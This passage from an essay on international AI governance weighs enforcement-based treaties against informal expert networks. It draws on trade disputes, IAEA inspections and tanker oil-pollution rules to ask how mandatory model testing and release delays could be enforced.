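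Downs and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this view. In their worked example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Both gain from the deal, but each could gain more for a while by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. Threatening to suspend the deal for two rounds is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even threatening to end it permanently can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger penalties, and an agreement to delay profitable AI models until they pass a test would probably be deep.

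The theory's best historical evidence comes from trade. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they reversed this rule, so that a ruling took effect unless every member rejected it. The timing fits the theory, but selection could also explain it, since governments may have accepted tougher enforcement because they had come to agree on free trade.

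The IAEA's record is open to the same objection. Most countries under its inspections have never tried to build a bomb, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what inspections achieve. Results are mixed among the countries that did try. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, states agreed to wider inspection rights in 1997. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb, and the agency could only report this to governments.

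The nuclear model also makes inspections voluntary in the countries where AI inspections would matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the five recognised nuclear powers can choose whether to accept them. An AI inspectorate on the same terms could examine laboratories in Norway but would need permission in the United States and China. Nuclear material is also scarce and hard to copy, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can duplicate them in hours. Large computing centres are easier to find than copied files, so an inspectorate would probably have to start there.

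### The case for informal networks

Supporters of networks see most failures to cooperate as practical problems. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, legal scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise, argued that states mostly break agreements because the rules are vague, they lack the capacity to comply, or circumstances have changed. The remedies are consultation, technical help and openness, all of which an informal group can offer. Punishment is burdensome and can damage cooperation on other matters.

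On this view, AI changes too quickly for a treaty. A network can revise its advice within months, and a government can join without giving up any powers. The Network kept meeting after the American government changed, whereas a treaty requiring new legal duties might have lost its most important member. A formal body could also do harm if states gave it a grand title but little money, because it would discourage anyone from building something better.

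Critics can point to the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution that some scholars had praised as a success for networks of experts. According to Downs and colleagues, its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. Critics could make a similar argument about the narrow scope of the Network's first guide.

Both camps cite the rules against oil pollution by tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater apart from oil. The tanks made ships more expensive and reduced cargo space, but almost all owners installed them.

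Supporters of the informal approach credit transparency, because an inspector can see a tank more easily than catch a ship discharging oil at night. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations can be true, because a port can punish only the violations its officials can detect.

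Governments stopped the ships in their own ports, under rules that all had agreed on, without a global inspectorate. A similar arrangement is emerging for AI, since the European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the EU market wherever its developer is based. But a government has complete control of a ship while it is docked, whereas closing one market doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

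### Matching the body to the task

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of task in mind. When testers agree on how to report uncertainty or score a benchmark, they all benefit from using the same method, and none gains much by secretly using another. Gray notes that states can solve such coordination problems with very little organisation. Downs and colleagues accept this, and argue for penalties in agreements that members would profit from breaking.

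Delaying a model's release is that kind of agreement. If one developer waits three months for a test and its rival doesn't, the rival gains customers. Sharing incident reports falls in between, because companies want to hear about each other's accidents but would rather not publicise their own. A network may therefore be enough for shared methods, while mandatory testing needs someone who can penalise those who refuse. Tests of dangerous abilities need both, since a shared method is useless if a developer refuses to provide its model.

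Downs and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group of states that are unlikely to break a demanding agreement, rather than a large group that can agree only on modest ones. For AI, such a group could include most signatories of the September call and use access to its combined market as leverage. It would begin without the United States and China, and its members would have to accept that some companies might release their best models elsewhere first. Downs and colleagues leave open whether states must choose between a demanding agreement and broad membership.
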